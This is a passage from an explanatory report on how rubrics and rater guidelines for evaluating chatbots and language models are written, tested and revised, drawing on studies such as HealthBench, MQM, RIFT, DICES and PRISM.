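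Hisada and colleagues tested judges on criteria of both kinds. Two physicians marked each answer, and the research team settled their disagreements. The best of nine judge set-ups agreed with the settled labels at a kappa of 0.70, while the two physicians agreed with each other at only 0.51. The comparison isn't quite fair to the physicians, because settled labels are easier to match than one colleague's opinion. On the study's own F1 measure, the judge scored 0.85 against the settled labels and the physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90, though the physicians had an advantage because their marks went into those labels. On a set of original English conversations, judges did slightly worse than physicians, at about 0.67 against 0.73.

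A model judge therefore seems to do about as well as a second physician, but it isn't perfectly consistent. When Hisada and colleagues had a model grade the same answers twice on the same criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

Ismail and colleagues report much closer agreement, with three judges matching the expert's label on 93–95% of 552 marks. These are plain percentages, so they aren't comparable with the figures above. Still, the criteria probably helped the judges agree with the expert, because a clinician had written each rubric from a model answer, with one requirement per criterion.

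### Counting errors in translations

Well before HealthBench, translation researchers used a different kind of checklist called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. It lists types of error, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar, wrong terminology and awkward style. The rater marks each error in a translation and gives it a type and a severity.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) scores translations by adding up points for errors, so lower scores are better. A major error adds 5 points, most minor errors add 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to count as a translation gets 25. Suppose a German leaflet tells parents to wait six hours between doses. If the English version says five hours, contains an awkward phrase and lacks a comma, it scores 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1.

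MQM doesn't require new criteria for each text, and it counts errors that nobody foresaw. But the rater has to be able to spot them, whereas a HealthBench physician can tell the judge exactly what to look for. MQM's severity levels are also coarse, so translating "six hours" as "five hours" and giving a hundred times the right dose could both be major mistranslations, at 5 points each.

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators, who could see the whole document, apply MQM to the output of leading systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, in two language pairs. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on scores from WMT's crowdworkers, who had not listed errors. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output, while the crowdworkers had placed some machine systems above human translators. Some automatic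 metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowdworkers did.

Both the raters and the method had changed, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the checklist. When Freitag and colleagues asked professionals for simple scores without an error list, the ranking was also closer to MQM's than to the crowd's, so expertise evidently accounted for much of the difference.

MQM is slow and needs trained raters. In 2024, WMT's main task adopted a simpler method called Error Span Annotation, in which the rater highlights each error, marks it as minor or major without naming its type, and then gives the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. Errors no longer carry fixed penalties, so the rater again decides how much they matter together. Researchers still use MQM, particularly to test automatic metrics.

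### Nine ways to write a bad rubric

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric faults developed from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The current version has nine faults, and the examples below follow those in the paper.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | 10 points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
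| Ungrounded verification | 10 points for correct totals on 30 invoices, with no list of the right totals |
| Non-atomic criterion | A single 10-point item for a clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging summary |
| Missing criterion | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, but only tone and grammar earn points |
| Rigid criterion | Code must use one particular library when others would work as well |
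| Misaligned criterion | A haiku about winter earns points for academic citations |
| Redundant criteria | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and being "easy to understand" |
| Hackable rubric | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for a memo's filename and 1 for the right recommendation |

Aich and colleagues classify the first three as reliability problems, because two graders could reasonably give different marks, and the other six as validity problems. Their list of nine leaves out simple sign errors, such as the minus in the chest-pain rubric that should be a plus.

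Checklist criteria can be hard to judge or can count the same requirement twice, and HealthBench has examples of both. The criterion "The response has no factually incorrect information" appears in eight of the 79 conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted. A reviewer called it impossible to judge because the grader gets no list of facts to check against. In a conversation about leg cramps, an answer earned 10 points for advising urgent care if there were signs of a blood clot and lost 10 for failing to. An answer without the advice therefore scored 20 points lower than the same answer with it, although the advice added only 10 points to the maximum.

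A criterion can also become misaligned when the setting changes. Hisada and colleagues took the rubric for a Brazilian conversation about chest pain and translated it into Japanese without adapting it. The rubric awarded 9 points for giving a Brazilian emergency number, and none of 54 answers earned them. When the researchers substituted 119, the Japanese number, 48 of the same 54 answers earned the points. This and a few other changes raised the score of one answer from Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.51 to 0.84.

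A missing criterion is harder to notice than a badly worded one because there is no wording for a reviewer to question. The fever-medicine rubric awards 3 points for covering what to do if the child spits the medicine out. A judge who applied this literally would award the points to a reply that tells the parent to give double the dose, and no other criterion would deduct them.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and another medical benchmark, had a model insert one clinical error into each, and graded both versions with the same rubric. The scores often didn't change. In one example, the error was a dose a hundred times too high. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors, and in 80% of reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

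Criteria that name a specific fact work best. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used highly specific rubrics to score pairs of correct and false answers. The correct answer scored higher in 79% of the hardest pairs, counting ties as half. Without the fact-checking criteria, the figure fell to 66%, mostly because far more pairs tied. Adding criteria for known errors also helped, but the rubric's author has to know which errors to expect. Checking answers against retrieved sources caught some of the other errors, but also flagged some of the original answers.

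Reviewers can check a rubric's wording carefully and still miss badly chosen weights. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks tended to give more points to less essential criteria. GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five experts, decided which criteria were essential, so this is a disagreement between human experts and a model, and the human experts may have been right in some cases.

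Models aren't yet good at diagnosing rubrics by reading them. Aich and colleagues introduced faults into good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if there was one. It was right 57% of the time but recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. Across the whole set, it named misalignment far too often. A statistical classifier identified the fault in 75% of the damaged rubrics, but it could compare each one with its undamaged original, and a new rubric has no such original.

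### Three requirements in one criterion

A bundled criterion, which RIFT calls non-atomic, puts several requirements under one set of points. Suppose a 6-point criterion requires at least one of three warning signs, and an answer includes one. The answer earns all 6 points, but it would earn only 2 if the criterion were split into three worth 2 points each. If the original criterion instead requires all three signs and the answer includes two, the answer earns nothing, but it would earn 4 after the split.

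With penalties, the effect on the score is reversed:

| Bundled criterion | Parts met | Points as a bundle | Points after splitting | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 for at least one of three | 1 | 6 | 2 | Falls |
| +6 for all three | 2 | 0 | 4 | Rises |
| −6 for at least one of three | 1 | −6 | −2 | Rises |
| −6 for all three | 2 | 0 | −4 | Falls |

If a P-point criterion is split into n equally weighted parts, an answer that meets k of them gets kP/n points. This equals the score under the unsplit criterion only if the answer meets none of the parts or all of them.

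Dixit and Hosseini measured how much bundling requirements into one criterion matters in practice. HealthBench Professional suits the experiment because it marks bundles with the phrases "at least one of the following" and "all of the following". About a third of its criteria contain one of these phrases. They split each bundle into separate criteria with equal shares of the points, left the rest of the rubric alone, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. If the bundling itself mattered, splitting the two kinds of bundle should move scores in opposite directions, whereas a judge that had merely become stricter would have lowered the scores for both.

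In conversations with an "at least one" bundle, splitting the bundle lowered the average score by about 8 percentage points with one judge and by 15.9 with another. In conversations with an "all of" bundle, it raised the score by 18.9 points, more than the 15.9 in the paper's headline. The researchers could check 219 "at least one" bundles part by part. In 52 of them, the answer had met exactly one part and so had received full points for the minimum.

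Many conversations contain no bundle, so the effect on the whole benchmark was smaller. Dixit and Hosseini had two judges each grade six models on the same 512 conversations. With every bundle split, the models' scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but their order stayed the same under both judges. The bundles had raised all six scores by similar amounts. When the researchers added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models 0.3 points apart changed places under one judge.

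The results on two other benchmarks fit the arithmetic. In MentalHealthBench, 53% of the "at least one" bundles are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. Splitting all the bundles in MentalHealthBench raised most models' scores, by up to 1.8 points. In LiveMedBench, splitting the "at least one" bundles lowered scores by less than a point. Answers to its questions less often met exactly one part of a bundle, and its rubrics average about six criteria, so a single bundle probably has less influence on the total.

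Someone who only wants to know which model is best could reasonably ignore these faults, but they matter to a hospital that requires a minimum score. One judge gave GLM-5.3 Flash 53.3% on the original rubric and 51.2% on the split one, so with a threshold of 53% the model would pass on the first and fail on the second. The faults also matter when developers use rubric scores as rewards in training. Once an answer contains one of the three warning signs, adding the others earns no extra reward under an "at least one" bundle.

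Dixit and Hosseini also had five models look for RIFT faults in HealthBench Professional, using an earlier list of eight. GPT-5.4 marked 29.6% of the criteria as bundled and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. But the share marked as bundled ranged from 11.4% to 29.6% depending on the model, and the share of rubrics marked as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The models agreed well on whether an answer met a criterion (kappas of 0.74 to 0.88) but poorly on whether a criterion was faulty (average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30). The high rates are therefore weak evidence that most of the criteria are bad, especially as Claude Opus 4.8 had named misalignment too often in the test by Aich and colleagues. The regrading experiment is stronger evidence because it relies on judgements of whether answers meet the criteria, on which the models agree.

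Even so, a changed score doesn't prove that the original was wrong. As Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge, the physician may have intended "at least one of". If a patient with chest pain should either call an ambulance or have someone drive them to hospital at once, an answer that recommends one of these deserves full points, and splitting the criterion would lower its score for not recommending both. An "all of" bundle can also be deliberate, because a dose without the interval between doses may be useless to the parent, or even harmful.

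Dixit and Hosseini nevertheless advise authors to write bundled requirements as separate items. This is good advice for lists of independent facts, but it goes too far as a general rule. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, similarly limits each criterion to a single requirement and has a second expert review every criterion and its weight. An author can follow such a rule without splitting a requirement that can be met in more than one way. "Tells the patient to get emergency care immediately" is a single requirement, and an answer can meet it by recommending either the ambulance or the car.

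## How are guidelines drafted and revised, and how much does the wording matter?

Authors usually discover the faults in a guideline or rubric by using it. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* advises authors to do a couple of the tasks themselves and write down each step, and warns that the first few tasks will often reveal inconsistencies. A short pilot would probably have caught two faults in the guide's own samples, where the good and bad examples of clear language are identical and the definition of a perfect score for completeness repeats the one for relevance.

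### Six weeks of labelling

Developers often buy comparison labels in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, that runs for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to throw out more of the early data. By week four or five, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

Suppose a developer wants comparison labels for a chatbot that answers household questions. Before the first batch, the guideline's author labels 50 pairs of replies and writes version 1.0 from the reasons behind those labels. In a pilot, five raters label the same pairs without seeing the author's answers, and the author reviews every pair on which anyone disagreed.

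Some disagreements between raters are slips, but others show a gap in the guideline. Suppose one reply to the parent of the feverish child asks for the child's weight instead of giving a dose. Two raters mark it down as unhelpful, and three prefer it because the dose depends on weight. Version 1.0 doesn't cover this case. The author adds a rule that a question counts as help if a safe answer depends on the user's reply, includes this example under the rule, and issues version 1.1.

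Pairs that the author and the raters have settled can serve as test items with known answers. The developer mixes them into the weekly batches to find raters who have misunderstood the guideline or stopped reading it. A short test can misjudge raters, though. If raters must get at least nine of ten items right, a rater who is right 90% of the time will fail in 26% of attempts, while one who is right 70% of the time will pass in 15%. Combining results over several weeks makes such mistakes rarer.

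The batches also include cases that the pilot didn't. Mercor recommends recording each question and its outcome in a shared spreadsheet, because new raters struggle to catch up if the answers exist only in a chat channel. The author can move frequent questions to a list in the guideline and turn any answer that would change a verdict into a rule.

Mercor also recommends numbering each version of the guidelines and recording which version the rater used for each label. Without that record, the developer may train on outdated labels or penalise a rater for a label that was correct at the time. Test items need version records too, because a new rule can make a known answer wrong.

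The record also helps the developer decide what to do with older labels. Suppose raters deliver 2,000 comparisons a week, and at the start of week three, version 1.2 adds a rule about recommending products by brand. If 3% of the pairs mention a brand, the developer can have raters redo about 120 of the first 4,000 comparisons and keep the rest. A new rule on how to weigh brevity against warmth would affect far more pairs, and it might be cheaper to discard all the comparisons from the first two weeks.

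Developers can seldom pause a contract to perfect the guideline because, according to Lambert, labelling firms plan their raters' time weeks or months ahead. Labels also work best when they compare answers from a recent version of the model being trained, so those from the first week can become less useful even if the guideline never changes.

### Grading changes the criteria

A longer pilot wouldn't give the author a complete first draft either, because people work out some of what they want while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who had built products with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to devise automatic checks for a model's output. In the standard task, the model had to name up to three well-known people or other entities in each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags. The participants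 chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the automatic checks matched their marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. The researchers called this criteria drift. For example, one participant didn't want the model to take the name Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another was happy with the name as long as the symbol was removed. The rule "no hashtags" is consistent with both preferences, and the difference matters only when an output includes a name taken from a hashtag.

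Another change was less clearly an improvement. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that their first rule was too strict. Or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do, and an author who does this whenever the model misses a requirement will end up with an evaluation that the model passes.

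One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, so those marks don't reflect their opinion of the output.

This was a small study of developers, most of them working on the same task, so it doesn't show how often trained raters change their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw.

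*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) examined criteria drift among experts. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five models each wrote criteria for three requests. They first saw only the request, then revised or added criteria after reading three replies.

The experts used the replies to catch errors they hadn't thought of. One dietitian, after reading a reply that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, added that an answer should not include either. But the experts also based criteria on features the replies already had. Before reading any replies, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. The models mostly described what was in the replies and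 didn't add criteria for what was missing.

Nobody in the study wrote criteria twice without seeing replies in between, so people may have added some criteria just because they had more time to think. Even so, it seems wise for experts to write their main requirements before they see any output, and to mark any they add later. Someone can then check whether a late addition corrects the first draft or only describes what the model tends to do.

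Raters' scores can change even when the guideline stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers scored research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher scored one idea in both rounds without being told it was repeated. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance. Individual scores were much less steady, and one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. The study is therefore better evidence of inconsistent scoring than of the shared drift described in its title.

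Between the rounds, the researchers tuned an AI system to the first set of scores and used it to choose new AI-generated ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the score of the repeated idea, which nobody had changed, rose by more. The increase may therefore not mean that the new ideas were better, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a real gain. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating control items in every round. In the six-week contract, the developer could include the same 50 pairs in weeks one and five. If raters change their verdicts on pairs that no new rule affects, the new rules probably aren't the reason.

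### More text or more examples?

If every dispute adds a rule, the guideline keeps growing. Mercor advises against workflows with dozens of steps because they make it harder for raters to get started. But raters themselves may want more detail. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) surveyed 298 professional raters for *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, and the raters named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work. They expected both fuller text and pictures to improve their labels.

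The researchers then tested this on 14,040 surgical images, in which 156 professionals and 708 crowdworkers outlined the instruments. Raters received one of three guidelines: a minimal text, an extended text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the extended text plus pictures. The researchers counted an error as severe when an outline had zero overlap with the correct one.

The extended text made almost no difference to severe errors, which rose by a median of 0.4% across the crowdworking platform and the four labelling companies. Adding pictures to the extended text reduced severe errors by a median of 34%, and by at least 14% for every provider. The pictures helped mainly with difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. Once raters had found an instrument, the pictures didn't make their outlines measurably more accurate.

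No group received pictures with the minimal text, so we can't tell whether the longer text helped when there were pictures. The choice of raters mattered more than the guideline. A professional's odds of making a severe error were about a tenth of a crowdworker's, while the guideline with pictures reduced the odds to slightly more than a third of those with the minimal text.

In a chatbot guideline, a sample reply with its verdict is the closest equivalent to a picture. The experiment suggests adding such samples for difficult cases before adding more explanation, but this may not apply to chatbots because outlining a surgical instrument is quite different from judging advice.

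Examples can also lead people to copy patterns they weren't meant to copy. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language models, with questions written by crowdworkers whose instructions included sample questions. On average, a dataset's most common word pattern appeared in 73% of the sample questions and about 61% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote. In one dataset, Quoref, about 36% of the sample questions began with "What is the name" or a close variant, compared with about 59% of the crowdworkers' questions.

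Some of this overlap is ordinary English, because the pattern for several datasets was "what" followed by a word such as "is" or "did", which is how many questions begin. A more convincing check, on two datasets, compared questions that crowdworkers wrote with and without samples. The pattern was much rarer in the questions written without samples.

The copying affected the models too. Across seven datasets, smaller models trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 24.5% lower on questions without it. When the researchers trained them on all the questions, the gap shrank to about 7%.

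These crowdworkers wrote material rather than rating it. A rater can't copy a phrase into a comparison label but could still learn a misleading cue. If every bad reply in the guideline is long, for example, raters may start to mark down long replies, though the study didn't test this. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different sample from a varied and growing pool of examples. In a rating project, the guideline's author could also include a comparison in which the long reply is the better of the two.

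### The same rules on different screens

The layout of the task can change the labels even if the definitions and examples stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 raters to five layouts. All the raters read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
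|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters marked the fewest tweets in either category when both questions were on one screen, possibly because a rater who has ticked one box feels done with the tweet. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common, because it takes the fewest clicks.

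The order of the questions had a smaller effect when raters answered both for one tweet before moving to the next. They marked 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which the paper summarises, the difference was in the same direction but much larger (46.6% against 39.3%), so its size depends on something other than the order.

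The researchers also trained a separate model on each set of labels and tested each model on labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, the models' average accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets ranged from 77.2% with the one-screen labels to 80.2%. This modest difference doesn't show that one layout gives better labels, because nobody knows the correct share of offensive tweets.

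Research on surveys suggests that the wording and order of questions affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. If the same is true of rating, wording and order should affect raters' judgements of whether a reply is patronising more than their judgements of whether it gives the dose on a medicine's label.

### Scores or choices

Developers often collect comparison labels because they believe people agree more easily on which of two replies is better than on what score a reply should get. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs of chatbot replies. Thirty-three graduate students scored individual replies from one to five and, on another occasion, chose the better reply in each pair or said that neither was better. Two students labelled each pair.

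Choices were about as reliable as scores. The students agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.40 when they chose directly, and 0.38 when the researchers converted their scores into choices.

The labels did differ, however. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by the same student's scores only 60% of the time, barely more often than two students' direct choices matched each other (59%). Only about a quarter of the most disputed items in one format were among the most disputed in the other, so a developer who discards disputed items would lose different data depending on the format.

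Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and choices measure related but different things. They may be right, but some of the mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency. No student did the same task twice, so the study could not check whether each student was consistent, and the scientists in the study by Zhang and colleagues were inconsistent even on an unchanged scale. The students' instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined. Specifying in the guidelines what raters should value might bring scores and choices closer together.

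### Tests on chatbot answers and model judges

How the replies are displayed can also matter. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, had 160 online participants compare pairs of chatbot answers. One display showed the answers as ordinary text. The other broke each answer into separate claims, faded those less relevant to the question, and linked similar claims in the two answers. With the second display, participants were about 5% more accurate and took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain in accuracy was 6.4% when participants were unsure of their choice.

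An answer counted as "accurate" if it matched the one chosen by the dataset's original raters, so the display may have improved agreement more than correctness. The display could help with the fever-medicine replies by placing "five hours" next to "six hours". Shi and colleagues consider it unsuitable for judging warmth or style, because those depend on the text as a whole.

Researchers can test wording much more cheaply on model judges and other models that label data than on human raters. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of an instruction without changing its meaning shifted a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

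Adding text to the instructions may help model judges more than it helped the raters of surgical images. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that more detailed instructions tended to make judges' scores more consistent across different prompts, and that changing the rating scale affected how reliable the measurements were.

Splitting a broad question can help both people and models. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) first asked raters one broad question about anti-immigrant hostility in TikTok comments. Agreement was low (a kappa of 0.175), so the study split the question in two. When a GPT model was later given the split version, its average agreement with human labels rose from 74% to 79%. With the broad question, the model had often marked comments as hostile because they combined a word related to immigration with a negative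 tone. The share of comments about welfare that it marked as hostile fell from 62% to 34% with the split version.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether a judge model reverses its verdict when the meaning of a criterion is reversed and the answer stays the same. Using 1,000 HealthBench conversations, it found that Gemma did so for only 16.8% of the pairs of original and reversed criteria, and Llama for 32.2%. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, since an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". That seems unlikely to explain all of them, however, and a judge that overlooks a reversed criterion will probably overlook a careful revision too.

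Developers can't rely on a model to predict how a new wording will affect human raters, and there is little direct evidence of how wording affects people who rate chatbots. The experiments by Dsouza and Kovatchev and by Shi and colleagues varied the response format and the display, but didn't test the effect of rewriting a rule. Lambert also notes that the effects of small changes to the interface haven't been studied well.

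A developer with a six-week contract can run the missing experiment by randomly giving half the raters version 1.1 and the other half version 1.2, then having both groups label the same pairs. It would need about 800 labels per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one from 52% to 59% in the tweet experiment, and somewhat more if each rater labels many pairs. At 2,000 comparisons a week, collecting the labels would take less than a week. The guideline author would still have to read the pairs on which the verdicts differed and decide which version got them right.

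## Should raters apply the guideline's view or give their own?

A guideline's author can settle a disagreement over two replies about fever medicine by reading the label on the bottle, but some disagreements can't be settled by checking a source. Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing mother into a care home. Reply A focuses on the strain on the user and leans towards the home, while reply B focuses on what children owe their parents and leans against it. Two careful raters can understand both replies and still prefer different ones. The developer can tell all the raters which kind of reply to prefer, or ask each of them which they think is better.

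*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) named these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. A prescriptive guideline tells raters to apply a stated standard whatever their own view, and a descriptive guideline asks them for their own view. Linguists make a similar distinction between prescriptive grammars, which set out how people should speak, and descriptive grammars, which record how they do.

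### What each kind of label is good for

A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels. If its raters went by their own opinions, the model would learn those opinions instead of the policy. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ between groups needs descriptive labels, because labels that follow a policy don't show what the raters themselves think.

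The choice also changes what a disagreement means. Under a prescriptive guideline, a disagreement is a fault to fix, because either a rater misapplied the rules or the rules had a gap, as in the pilot where version 1.0 didn't cover a reply that asked for the child's weight. Under a descriptive guideline, the disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to find, or it may come from a misclick. Röttger and colleagues point out that such mistakes are hard to detect without a correct label to check against. For the same reason, a low kappa measures at most how much people disagree about the subject, and isn't a sign that descriptive data is poor.

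Descriptive labels need many more raters. If 40% of a population would call a chatbot's reply unsafe, a random panel of five people will have a majority for "unsafe" about 32% of the time. Anyone who saw only the panel's verdict would then be wrong about the majority view, and would never learn how large the minority was.

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that the type of guideline should also determine who does the rating. For descriptive labels, Bhandari recommends a varied pool or people from the group that the posts attack. If the codebook is precise, Bhandari considers unrelated raters good enough. That seems too optimistic, because raters can't apply a rule against coded insults if they don't recognise them. Kim and colleagues, whom Bhandari also cites, found that outsiders were less likely than the people who wrote the posts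 to pick up implicit references to bullying.

Labels are least useful when a project never chose between the guideline's view and the raters' own. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of abusive language and couldn't clearly assign two of them to either approach. For one of these, Talat and Hovy gave raters 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, including whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. The labels therefore reflect both a policy and the raters' own opinions of certain hashtags, and later users of the data can't separate the two.

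### Sixty raters and 200 tweets

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 crowdworkers in the UK into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

The personal-view group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The detailed-rules group decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. It had a link to full guidelines and was told to set personal feelings aside. The short-definition group also decided whether each tweet met the criteria, but received only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one.

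| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed rules produced far more agreement, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. Raters given the short definition agreed no more than raters who simply gave their opinion, and there was no systematic difference between these two groups in which tweets caused disagreement. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views. If so, a developer who writes one sentence on what "harmful" means may believe that the labels reflect company policy when they mostly reflect the raters' own views.

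The tweets were unusually hard, because the researchers picked only those from an older dataset on which three earlier raters had split two to one. The kappas of 0.15 and 0.20 therefore exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary tweets, and the 0.78 is more impressive. The comparison also has a small flaw, because the prompt for the short-definition group left out the instruction to set feelings aside. The rules may not account for the whole gap, though the missing instruction probably explains little of it.

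The experiment can't show whether the rules were right. We can calculate from the published figures that raters with detailed rules gave one of the two labels a little over 80% of the time, but we can't tell which one, because swapping "hateful" and "not hateful" throughout leaves kappa unchanged. Rules that left a persecuted minority off the list of protected groups could have produced just as much agreement.

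### Anthropic leaves the terms open

When Anthropic collected comparison labels for an early chatbot, it mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the helpfulness task, raters asked the model for help with anything that could be done in text and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

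The researchers wanted to test training methods and said that defining the terms wasn't their goal. They thought human feedback is most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down, which is a good argument against starting with a long rulebook. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

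Bai and colleagues agreed with their raters on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, a level of agreement they called poor. If chance agreement is 50%, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26, not far above the personal-view group's 0.20 on the tweets, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Some of the disagreement was probably noise, because the largest reward model, trained on many raters' labels, matched the researchers slightly more often than the raters did.

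The instructions didn't leave everything to the raters' judgment. A linked page told them never to reward an invented air fare, to distrust web links, and to mark down a chatbot that claimed to have pets or a son. That last rule would have counted against the remark about years in restaurant kitchens. Raters still often preferred replies with broken links. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts.

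The open questions also didn't lead to a model with many views. Anthropic combined the labels to train reward models that applied the same standard to every user, which averaged out the raters' differing ideas of helpfulness. The average also represented few people, since at one stage about 20 raters had supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic later sent its priority tasks to a regular group of about 30. Of the 28 in that group who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had avoided the question of how deployed models should behave. That is reasonable in an experiment on training methods, but a company that releases a product has to answer the question.

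### Keeping every rater's answer

Other researchers have kept the individual answers, together with information about who gave them. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes safety ratings for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In one part, 123 raters in the US each judged the same 350 conversations, whereas most projects have three to five raters per conversation. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of "unsafe".

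In-house safety experts, who also write rater guidelines, labelled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A manager with a prescriptive guideline would treat most of these differences as raters' mistakes and arrange more training. A manager with a descriptive guideline would take them as a sign that the company's standard is much stricter than most people's. The labels don't show which reading is right, because the experts may notice dangers that others miss or may be too cautious.

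Aroyo and colleagues still had to decide whose answers counted. They removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Most of these raters were probably careless, but someone who sincerely found all 350 conversations harmless would have looked the same. The researchers say that separating sincere differences from noise needs more work. Claims about whole groups of raters also need care, because Latino raters agreed with one another most by one measure and white raters did by two others.

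Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave participants no guideline on what makes a good reply. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on subjects they chose. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Beforehand, participants had rated how much various qualities matter in a chatbot. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. Matching the user's values averaged 54, and answers varied widely in both directions. These ratings give a developer a rough idea of which prescriptive rules will be contentious. Hardly anyone would object to a rule that a reply must give the right interval between doses, but a rule in favour of care homes would offend many people. People who agree that a chatbot should be factual may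 still disagree about which claims are true.

PRISM also casts some doubt on the idea that each rater already has a settled view to record. The priorities participants stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular model. Kirk and colleagues think that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Participants came from many countries, but all spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *PRISM-X* (2026) has since used the data to study personalised fine-tuning, which adapts a model to an individual user's preferences.

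### Variation for its own sake

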